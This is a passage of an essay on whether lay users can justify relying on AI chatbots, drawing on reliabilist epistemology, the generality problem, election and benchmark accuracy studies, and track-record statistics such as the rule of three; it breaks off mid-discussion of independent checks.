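# Can ordinary users justify relying on an AI system in a particular context?

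## Being reliable and being able to show it

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini use these models to answer questions on almost any subject, in ordinary prose and within seconds. Many of the answers are correct, but some are false, and a reader who does not already know the subject often cannot tell which. A person who acts on an answer, for example by filing a tax return or changing the dose of a medicine, may later have to explain why they thought the system was good enough for that purpose. Their explanation depends on how they judged the system and their own ability to check it. What makes such an explanation good is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief.

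Take an invented case. A bookkeeper and a person with no accounting training put the same question to the same system: a self-employed designer has bought a laptop for both work and private use, so how much of the price counts as a business expense this year? The system answers that the designer may deduct the share that matches the business use, all of it in the year of purchase. The bookkeeper knows the rule, and also the exceptions that would spread the cost over several years. The other person, the lay user, knows neither. (A lay user is anyone without expertise in the subject of the question; a surgeon asking about tax is one too.) Both believe the answer, and the answer happens to be true. Three questions remain:

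- Is the system reliable, meaning that it produces true answers at a high enough rate for this use?
- Is each of the two people justified in believing the answer?
- Can either of them defend relying on the system, by giving reasons, open to other people's scrutiny, for thinking it reliable on questions like this one?

Whether an AI system is reliable and whether its user can show that it is are separate questions. The system may be excellent even though a lay user's only evidence is that the answer sounded right. A bookkeeper may also show a client a careful record of last year's answers, in good faith, and be wrong about the system because the company has since replaced the model.

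### Justified without being able to say why

One well-known theory of justification sets a standard that lay users can meet fairly easily. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, a view called process reliabilism. Sight, memory and careful reasoning justify beliefs because they are mostly right, whereas wishful thinking and guesswork are often wrong and so do not. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because eyesight is more reliable up close. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, and he thought the ordinary notion of justification was too vague to set an exact rate.

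He said explicitly that the believer need not know any of this. His example is a person who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has long since forgotten the evidence. That person may be unable to justify the belief when asked, yet the belief is still justified. By the same reasoning, the lay user could be justified in believing the answer about the laptop without being able to offer any reason for it.

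Schmidt and Blatt (2026) distinguish external from internal justification in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. A belief has external justification if the process behind it is reliable, whether or not anyone knows it. Internal justification consists of the reasons a person has for thinking the process reliable. To defend relying on a system, a user needs internal justification based on reasons that other people can examine. A lay user who remembers dozens of answers that turned out well, but kept no record of them, has some internal justification but a weak defence.

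Goldman saw that external justification was not enough. He imagined a man, Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are not genuine. Jones ignores them and keeps believing the memories, which are accurate. Most people would call those beliefs unjustified, although a reliable process produced them. Goldman therefore added a condition that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable way of thinking available, such as properly weighing evidence they already had, that would have led them to give it up. A lay user who reads a credible report that this system invents tax rules and ignores it is in Jones's position, even if the report is mistaken.

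In *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, Rabinowitz (2006) recounts a harder objection. Many people would deny that a reliable clairvoyant's beliefs are justified, which suggests that forming mostly true beliefs is not enough for justification. A lay user of a chatbot is in a similar position, since they get mostly correct answers without knowing how the chatbot produces them. The user has usually seen some answers turn out well, which the clairvoyant need not have, but that experience is already a reason to trust the chatbot, and so a form of internal justification.

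### Computational reliabilism

With computers there is a further difficulty, which is that nobody can follow a large computation step by step. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge, and essentially opaque to a person who, by nature, could not know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, took up the sceptical challenge for computer simulations: if researchers cannot check the steps, what entitles them to believe the results? They answered with an adaptation of Goldman's theory, computational reliabilism. Slightly reworded, the formula runs:

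A person is justified in believing a statement whenever they believe it because of a reliable computer simulation.

The statement p can be any true or false statement about the results, and "reliable" means that the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek use Goldman's example of an espresso machine to explain why reliability is valuable. A bad machine makes a good cup only by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes another one tomorrow more likely, as long as the machine stays in the kitchen.

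The formula does not require S to give reasons. Durán and Formanek add that requirement separately, because a simulation's reliability depends on the reliability of other things. In one of their examples, a well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from a random distribution, so researchers cannot trust the results if the random-number generator's output is not random. For a strict process reliabilist, it is enough that every link in such a chain is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek object that this view cannot explain why scientists work so hard to test their simulations, and gives no way to judge how good the tests are. So at this second step they bring back the JJ-principle, which Goldman's followers reject. Under this principle, a method yields justified belief only if the method itself is justified. A researcher may believe a result because the simulation is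 reliable, but anyone who claims that a test shows the simulation to be reliable must explain why the test deserves trust. Durán and Formanek list four sources for such reasons, from formal testing to expert knowledge, and admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

They had in mind researchers, who can cite measurements and tested software. In a later chapter, Durán extends the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. When the theory is applied to a chatbot used by the public, a lay user can meet one half of it without the other, fully satisfying the formula but being unable to give reasons when asked.

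### Reliability belongs to the user and the system together

In the formula, m is a piece of computing. Schmidt and Blatt think this is a mistake, since a simulation does not form beliefs. A person looks at a result, interprets it and then believes something, and that last stretch is as much a part of the process as the computation. (Goldman had drawn the boundary at the other end. With some hesitation, he counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as the process, so that on his account the text on the screen would be an input.)

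Their example is a robot with a camera and object-recognition software. The screen shows the label "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may well conclude beyond any reasonable doubt that there is a door ahead, while someone who knows the software's limitations will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs for one person and an unreliable way for another. Schmidt and Blatt make the same point with a radiation map drawn by a rescue robot. The map shows only radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who does not know this could think an empty area is safe when there is radiation from another source.

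They accept that the reliability of the whole depends to a large degree on the machine's own accuracy. In a footnote they call the machine's reliability "computer reliability" and that of the whole "human-computer reliability". For chatbots, we can call them system reliability, which is how often the system's own outputs are correct, and user-system reliability, which is how often the beliefs that a given user forms with it are correct.

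Made-up figures show how far apart these can lie. Suppose the system answers 100 tax questions and gets 90 right. The lay user believes all 100 answers, and 90 per cent of the resulting beliefs are true. The bookkeeper spots eight of the ten wrong answers, sets them aside and believes the other 92, of which 90 are true, or about 98 per cent. If the lay user also misreads five of the correct answers, taking a deduction from taxable income for a refund of the same amount, say, the lay user's figure drops to 85 per cent. For a use that calls for 95 per cent, the bookkeeper with the system is reliable and the lay user with the very same system is not. (The bookkeeper pays for the better figure with eight questions that still need an answer.)

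Schmidt and Blatt argue from examples and report no experiment, so the size of the gap for real users and real chatbots still needs to be measured. Their conceptual point seems right, though. "My bookkeeper uses it and has never had a problem" is evidence about the bookkeeper and the system together. A lay user, who would have believed the eight wrong answers, cannot justify relying on the system on that evidence alone.

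### Testimony or instrument reading

People already rely on many sources they cannot inspect, such as other people's word and thermometer readings. An AI answer resembles both, which matters because trusting a person and trusting an instrument are justified in different ways.

Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that testimony is the familiar source of knowledge that most resembles a chatbot's output. But when a student mentions being from Vermont, the listener assumes that the student knows this and is sincere. Knowledge, on most accounts, requires belief, and sincerity requires that what one says could differ from what one believes. Magnus holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so neither assumption applies to them. Elizabeth Fricker, in a talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023), called the output of such systems fake testimony.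 Sparrow et al., in *The Testimony Gap* (2025), focus instead on responsibility, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If an accountancy firm offered the chatbot under its own name and accepted responsibility for each answer, the lay user would be relying on the firm's word.

On the other side, a Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), starts by observing that AI systems often act much like human experts, and that people face the same sort of choice about which systems to rely on as they do with experts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets aside the question of inner states. It adopts a reliabilist view, on which a system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth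 reliably.

People rely on a thermometer without asking whether it is sincere. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats beliefs from chatbots as a special sort of instrument-based belief. It describes chatbots as "surrogate experts", tools that cannot testify but can pass on what real experts have said. It also notes a difference: with most instruments, some expert understands the workings and can assure everyone else that the instrument is in order, but no expert can do that for everything a chatbot outputs. A specialist can still confirm or reject a particular answer, and an engineer can describe the conditions under which errors are likely.

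The instrument model is the more useful of the two for someone who has to defend relying on a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot has I-beliefs. A person can in principle measure how often a device gives correct results, and show this to others, without a theory of machine minds.

### Believing by default

The testimony model is attractive for lay users because it might let them rely on an AI system without having reasons to trust it. Graham (2016) describes a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. The listener has no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Philosophers disagree about whether the listener may simply believe her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main camps. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable,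 and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, say people may believe what they hear unless they have a "defeater" (a reason to think the statement false or unlikely to be true) that nothing else has overturned.

The best argument for extending the default to AI answers starts from how little people can check of what anyone tells them. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about that person's honesty, yet seems justified in following the directions. Similarly, a lay user who cannot judge the chatbot's answer about the laptop cannot judge the bookkeeper's either, and learned most of what they know about bookkeepers' competence from other people. A rule strict enough to forbid believing the chatbot might therefore also forbid believing the bookkeeper. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025)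 suggests that people who accept a chatbot's answers without citations probably follow the default rule already, though a common practice can be a bad one.

Tyler Burge gave the default a deeper rationale, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* summarises in three steps. Speech and writing are signs of thought with a definite content, such thought is a sign of a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth, other things being equal. Burge calls the resulting status entitlement, and a person can have it without being able to cite reasons. A defender of AI answers could say that chatbots now reason well enough to count as rational sources, or that their text derives from people who were rational sources. Against the second reply, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out that a model trained on human text inherits the products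 of testimony without its standing, and that the text's human origin lends support only where the corrections people make to one another's claims survive the training.

Reductionists also have an example. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report but would still be foolish to believe it, because they know nothing about how the aliens' sentences relate to the facts. A lay user who knows nothing about how a chatbot works is in a similar position. Magnus likewise rejects an unquestioning attitude to chatbots and wants any belief in their output to rest on reflection.

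A defeater cancels the default by making a particular statement unlikely to be true. Most users have heard that chatbots make things up, and Heersmink and colleagues give a 2023 example in which ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, about three centuries late. Knowing this need not cancel the default, just as knowing that people lie does not stop anyone believing a stranger about Spokane. Knowing that a system sometimes errs is not a defeater if it gets 98 in 100 tax questions right, but it is if the system gets only 40 right. Lay users do not know how accurate the system is, so they cannot tell whether the default still holds without the kind of evidence that the default was supposed to make unnecessary.

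Some philosophers take a middle position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hybrid. They hold that if the speaker really is reliable, the hearer needs only enough reason to make belief not irrational. This seems the fairest verdict on the lay user with the laptop question. The user's belief would be justified if a few earlier answers had turned out well, there was no sign of trouble, and the system was in fact good at tax. But a client or tax inspector who asks why the user relied on the system is asking for evidence of how often it is right, and "I had no reason to doubt it" provides none. So even if the non-reductionists are right about justification, the user needs positive grounds to defend relying on the system.

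## Which context the claim is about

Any figure for how often a system is right applies to a particular set of questions. The lay user who asked about the laptop could truthfully say that they consulted a chatbot, that they consulted this particular model, that they asked this model about tax, or that they asked it about a mixed-use purchase in one typed sentence without mentioning the price. The model may be right 95 per cent of the time under one of these descriptions and 60 per cent under another. Magnus therefore thinks it makes no sense to quote a single percentage of true answers for chatbots. The rate depends on the product, the date, the topic and small differences in the prompt.

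### The generality problem

Philosophers ran into this difficulty with Goldman's theory long before chatbots. Reliability is a tendency, and only something repeatable can have one. But each belief comes from a series of events that happens only once. To call that series reliable, someone has to say what type of process it belongs to, and it always belongs to many types.

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who sees a maple tree through a window on a sunny afternoon. Her belief that there is a maple nearby is clearly justified. The process that produced it can be classed as sight, which is fairly reliable, as judging a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, which may be very reliable, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which is usually unreliable. Until reliabilists say which of these types counts,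 we cannot use their theory to determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle, so that nobody can choose a type case by case to fit the verdict they already favour. Its verdicts must be plausible. And it must explain justification by reliability, which rules out types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", since these covertly bring in a different theory of justification.

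The first condition matters most for AI. Even with honestly reported figures, a company advertising its chatbot can nearly always find some description under which the chatbot does well, and a critic can find one under which it does badly.

### What the proposed solutions offer a user

The types of process that come to mind first are everyday ones, such as careful perception or a hasty glance. Conee and Feldman argue that these are too broad. A hasty glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden, but not to count its leaves. "Asking a chatbot" and "asking a chatbot about tax" are also too broad.

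William Alston looked to psychology instead. He proposed that the relevant type is the function that actually operates in the person's mind, leading them from certain features of what they see to a belief. Conee and Feldman answer that many such functions operate at once, some broader than others. Choosing the narrowest possible type does pick out just one, but it can make a nonsensical method count as reliable. They imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have that many notches, the narrowest type is perfectly reliable. Describing an AI system's process too narrowly creates a similar problem. "This system giving this answer to exactly this question" is always right if the answer is true and always wrong if it is false, so calling that process reliable just repeats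 that the answer is true.

Mark Heller thought that the conversation settles which type of process a speaker means, because people use the word "reliable" every day without confusion. Conee and Feldman grant that it sometimes does, as when someone lists three ways of starting an old car and then calls the one they used reliable. But most conversations about knowledge contain no such list, and a speaker can have the wrong process in mind. For example, an onlooker may think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse when she recognised its song.

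Two later proposals are more useful to someone choosing a context for an AI system. James Beebe suggested in 2004 that the relevant type is the broadest class within which no further factor affects accuracy. Critics objected that some further factor nearly always does, so the class keeps shrinking until it holds only true beliefs or only false ones. Juan Comesaña tied the type to what the person bases the belief on. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) argues that this fails as a general solution. Comesaña's proposal still picks out a real difference between the two people with the tax question, because the lay user bases the belief on the answer alone, while the bookkeeper also relies on its fit with a rule they know.

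None of these solutions has won general agreement, according to the overview of the topic on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers. Bishop argues that the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because it comes up whenever someone reflects on a belief and supports it by citing the reliability of its source. Conee, in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that some rival theories escape it. Bishop seems to be right about users who have to defend relying on a system, because "It's usually right about this sort of thing" is a claim about a type, whichever theory of justification is correct.

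But the user has an easier task than the philosophers, since they need a class of questions for one decision and not a rule for all beliefs. Heller's idea also works better here than it does for knowledge in general, because a defence is a conversation, and the user and the tax inspector can agree on what the claim covers. Beebe's rule makes a good working guide if the user stops dividing early enough. It is worth splitting a class by some feature of the questions if:

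- accuracy differs noticeably with and without the feature;
- the user can recognise the feature before knowing whether the answer is right;
- each part still contains enough checked answers to estimate a rate.

Insurers do much the same when they set premiums by age and type of car but not by the colour of the driver's socks.

### When an average misleads

Suppose a system gets 99 per cent of routine tax questions right and 59 per cent of unusual ones, and that nine in ten of the questions people ask it are routine. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 9 of the 900 routine ones wrong and 41 of the 100 unusual ones. That makes 50 errors, so its overall accuracy is 95 per cent.

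The system is 95 per cent accurate overall, but its accuracy is not 95 per cent on either the usual or the unusual questions. Someone who asks only unusual questions will get a wrong answer about two times in five. Unusual questions make up a tenth of the total but account for more than four-fifths of the errors.

If the lay user cannot tell whether their question about the laptop is routine, and has no reason to think it differs from what other people ask, 95 per cent is a fair estimate. But they may well have such a reason, because people often look for help when something about their situation is odd. If half of this user's questions are unusual, the figure for this user is 79 per cent. The bookkeeper can pick out the routine questions and use the system only for those. The same test results would then support a claim of 99 per cent by the bookkeeper and at best 95 per cent by the lay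 user.

### How far accuracy varies in current systems

The tax figures are invented, but recent tests have found large differences of this kind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, and wrote close variants of each by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing details of a picture. They dropped a question and its variants if fewer than three in four people could solve the original. After a further check for ambiguous or faulty questions, 136 families of four questions remained. Each model answered every question six times, without tools such as web search.

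The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also worked out how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 per cent on single tries and 63 per cent on the stricter measure.

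Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row only about 61 per cent of the time. The leading models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly changed between one try at a question and four. Yet failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other three in its family. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three had 11 in total. So even four nearly identical questions can be too broad a class for a single claim about reliability.

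Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, although only 58 per cent of the questions came with a picture. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, so the share is approximate, but a second model arrived at 72 per cent. On the stricter measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5 per cent in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 70 per cent in vision. When the researchers turned its reasoning effort down from high to low, the mathematics score fell to 55 per cent, but the vision score fell only to 67 per cent. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people. A lay user who types in the price of the laptop is therefore using a different process from one who uploads a photograph of the receipt, and a good record with typed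 questions is weak evidence of accuracy with photographs.

Users cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict where a model will do badly. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of question and found that models tended to do badly on the kinds people did well on (a correlation of −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, among the easiest tasks for people, were among the hardest for the models.

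The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the scores do not estimate everyday accuracy. None of the scores is about tax, either. The differences in score between kinds of question are better evidence than the scores themselves.

### Several error rates for one election

Questions about how to vote are closer to what most people ask. Just before the US midterm elections, the broadcaster NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reports on a test of seven AI products with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and its own account is *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics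 contained an outdated or wrong fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across all the products, 5.9 per cent of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The products refused to answer, failed or gave no answer for 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

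Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had collected some of the answers through its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A Meta spokesman had made a similar objection in 2024, calling similar findings "meaningless" because they did not match what chatbot users would normally see (Fortune, 2024).

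The companies are right that the API and the app are different contexts of use. But that difference is a reason to test both, and "may not have been active" is not evidence that the app makes fewer mistakes. A voter who uses the app can treat the one-in-three figure as a serious warning, though not as a measurement of the app.

Other researchers tested chatbots on the same year's elections and got quite different numbers. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put voters' questions from ten states to six models (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of the English questions and Meta's Muse Spark to 61 per cent. Across all six models, the figure was 71 per cent in English and 55 per cent in Spanish. In May, Bloomberg Government described a Forum AI study of four chatbots (*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*,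 2026). In October, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, 2026).

| Source | Task | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Answer common questions about how to vote | An outdated or wrong fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Answer voters' questions in ten states, in English | An outdated or wrong answer | 12% |
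| de la Fuente and colleagues | The same | An outdated, wrong or incomplete answer | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government | Answer questions about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Write a voter guide for an address | Not stating the congressional district | 48% |

The studies differ in the products they tested, their dates, their tasks and their standards. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, the failure rate more than doubles if incomplete answers count as failures. They also chose states where election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figures probably overstate the error rate for the country as a whole. Accuracy may also depend on who is asking. Researchers at MIT are studying how election answers vary between users, but they told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was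 too early for definite conclusions about accuracy.

### How accurate is accurate enough

A claim of reliability also needs a standard, because the system has to be right often enough for the use in question. How often that is depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *G* what the user gains by acting on a right answer, and *L* what they lose by acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting pays when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

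*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the answer has to be right more than half the time. If the loss is 19 times the gain, it has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, more than 99 per cent.

Suppose a correct claim for the laptop would save the lay user 50 dollars in tax, and a wrong one would cost 950 dollars in penalties and fees. Acting on the answer of the system described earlier would then gain the user an average of 40 dollars for a routine question (99 per cent of 50, minus 1 per cent of 950), but lose an average of 360 dollars for an unusual one. A user who went by the overall accuracy of 95 per cent would expect to break even, which is wrong for both kinds of question.

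The formula treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Someone who claims too little pays some extra tax, while someone who claims too much may face a penalty. In the election test, fewer than half of the faulty answers could have misled a voter. A person who could not afford to lose 950 dollars would also have good reason to set the threshold above 95 per cent.

Philosophers disagree about pragmatic encroachment, the idea that the stakes affect what a person knows or is justified in believing, as well as what they should do. Schmidt and Blatt explain it with a well-known pair of cases. A driver with a cheque to deposit sees a long queue at the bank on Friday, remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, and goes home. In one version, missing the deposit would mean a small fine, and in the other it would be disastrous. The bank opens on Saturday in both versions. Many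 people would say that the driver knew this in the first version but not in the second, where they should have checked the opening hours.

Schmidt and Blatt conclude that, if pragmatic encroachment is real, higher stakes require the process to produce true beliefs at a higher rate and the person relying on it to give more thorough reasons for thinking that it does. Purists reject pragmatic encroachment. They hold that knowledge depends on things like evidence and truth, and that the driver with more to lose knows just as much but would be reckless not to check. Purists avoid the awkward result that two people with the same memory of the same opening hours could differ in what they know only because one owes more money.

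Someone defending their use of an AI system does not need to settle this dispute. Both sides agree that the driver should check before acting when the stakes are high, and the same applies to a user who files a tax return based on an AI system's answer. But the stakes do not solve the generality problem. Conee and Feldman point out that context can raise or lower the standard for calling something reliable without determining which type of process has to meet it. A user who knows that they need 95 per cent reliability still has to specify which questions that figure should cover.

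### Better than the alternatives

A user might reply that 95 per cent is an unfair standard, because nothing else they could use would meet it. The political scientist Yamil Velez made a similar point about voters, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was important to ask what the alternative is, since few voters will spend hours researching their options in a county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended a web search over AI tools, but the tools were becoming more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge information online, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine would be "ecstatic".

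The argument is strongest when a person has to act one way or another. A voter must turn up on some day or not vote at all, so it makes sense to use the best source available if it is right 80 per cent of the time. The lay user can instead leave the laptop out of the tax return. Suppose a web search gives the right answer to this sort of question 80 per cent of the time and the chatbot 90 per cent. If claiming the laptop gains the user 50 dollars when the answer is right and loses 950 when it is wrong, acting on the search loses 150 dollars on average and acting on the chatbot loses 50. The user would do better not to claim the laptop than to act on either. Even a bookkeeper who is right 99 per cent of the time would not be worth a 60-dollar fee for this one question.

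The answer also depends on which alternatives the AI system is compared with. Velez was talking about what voters are likely to do, which is the right comparison for deciding whether chatbots are good for elections overall. But a person defending their own choice has to consider what they could easily have done instead. A voter can usually find a registration deadline on the state's election website in a few minutes, so "I would only have searched the web anyway" is a poor reason for not looking there.

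The claim that a chatbot is better than a web search for some use also needs evidence, namely error rates for both on the same kind of question. Caulfield's remark about students was an informed guess at one of those rates.

### How a regulator fixes the context

Drug regulators deal with the generality problem in practice by having the applicant choose the context and write it down before testing. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It sets out seven steps:

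1. State the question that the AI model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do, what it covers, and whether other evidence will be used alongside its output.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
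6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

One of the FDA's examples is an imaginary drug with a life-threatening side effect. A company wants to use a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk of it, so that they can go home after a dose while the others stay under observation. If the model alone decides, the risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and a wrong prediction could send someone home to have a dangerous reaction far from treatment. The company therefore needs stronger evidence than it would for a model whose output staff check by other means. If the evidence falls short, the company can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously, add safeguards, or change the model.

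The procedure ties the choice of context to a particular decision and requires the company to commit to it in advance. This makes it much harder to run the tests first and then pick the description under which the model did best, which is the kind of case-by-case selection that Conee and Feldman ruled out. The procedure does not determine which context is the right one in the philosophers' sense.

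A private user can use the second step without the rest. For the bookkeeper, the context of use might be the current version of this system, with web search on, answering typed questions about routine purchases by self-employed people, where a mistake would cost no more than 950 dollars. The lay user could write nearly all of that, but could not honestly include "routine", because recognising a routine purchase requires knowing the exceptions. They would have to either make a claim about tax questions in general, where accuracy is lower, or find a feature they can recognise themselves, such as a price below a limit that the tax authority publishes.

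## What a user's own checks can establish

A user who has written down a context of use can test the system in it. The bookkeeper might ask a few dozen questions about routine purchases, work out the right answers from the tax rules, and count the system's mistakes. If there are none, the bookkeeper will naturally trust the next answer of the same kind. This is a track-record argument, and it is probably the plainest defence a user can offer. How much it proves depends on how many answers the user checked, how they chose them and what they compared them with. Suppose for now that the user never misjudges an answer. (Real checkers miss errors, which weakens all the results below.)

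### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The user chooses questions that belong to the context of use.
2. The system answers them.
3. The user finds the right answers in some other source and marks each of the system's answers right or wrong.
4. From the share of wrong answers, the user infers an error rate for all questions in that context.
5. The user applies this rate to the next answer, which nobody has checked.

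Philosophers often treat track records as the best evidence of who is an expert. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that lay people seldom know what an expert has believed in the past and would struggle to judge whether it was true. Anyone can collect sixty answers from a chatbot in an afternoon, but judging them is still a problem. The bookkeeper can work out the correct answers, while the lay user has to keep to questions whose answers they can look up, such as worked examples published by a tax authority.

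### How much a clean run proves

If a system's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it answers *n* questions in a row correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A system that gets 5 per cent of questions wrong therefore has a 36 per cent chance of passing a 20-question test without a mistake.

To find out what a clean run does rule out, statisticians look for the error rate at which such a run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

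*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. It is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

| Checked answers, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Doctors know the shortcut as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 patients can rule out a death rate much above 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

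The bound only limits how high the error rate is likely to be, and the true rate may be much lower. Twenty correct answers are consistent with an error rate of 12 per cent or 0.1 per cent. A test that allows no mistakes can also fail good systems, since one that is right 98 per cent of the time has only a 30 per cent chance of answering 59 questions correctly in a row. A test that allows one mistake needs 93 questions to support the same 5 per cent bound. The user has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because someone who adds questions after a disappointing result will pass bad systems more often than the calculation allows.

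A Bayesian calculation starts with the user's earlier belief about the error rate, called the prior, and updates it using the checks. Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare this method with the rule of three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They argue that prior information is especially valuable when no errors have been found, partly because different priors meant to represent "no information" then give conflicting results. After 20 clean checks, a prior that treats every error rate as equally likely gives an estimate of 4.5 per cent, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.4 per cent. A user with real information can make a better estimate than either. If the user judges published tests on similar questions to be as informative as 40 checked answers with 4 mistakes, then 20 clean checks bring the estimate to 4 in 60, or 6.7 per cent.

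Winkler and his co-authors also warn that using the upper bound out of caution can lead to a worse decision. In the laptop claim, the user stands to gain 50 dollars or lose 950. After 20 clean checks, a user who takes the upper bound of 13.9 per cent as the chance of error will expect to lose 89 dollars on average by acting on the answer, while one who uses the 4.5 per cent estimate will expect to gain about 5. The estimate is therefore better for a private decision. When the user has to justify the decision to a tax inspector, though, the bound has the advantage of not depending on the user's earlier beliefs, which the inspector may not share.

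### Choosing the questions

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so that a right answer to one question does not make a right answer to the next more likely. Asking the same question 59 times breaks this assumption, and asking 59 similar questions breaks it to some degree. Kelly and colleagues found a weak link between errors within families of four similar questions, measuring 0.09 to 0.20 for the twelve best models on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). If errors on tax questions clustered to the same degree, 60 questions in 15 such families would count as 38 to 47 unrelated ones under a standard correction from survey statistics. The bound after a run with no errors would then be 6 to 8 per cent instead of 5.

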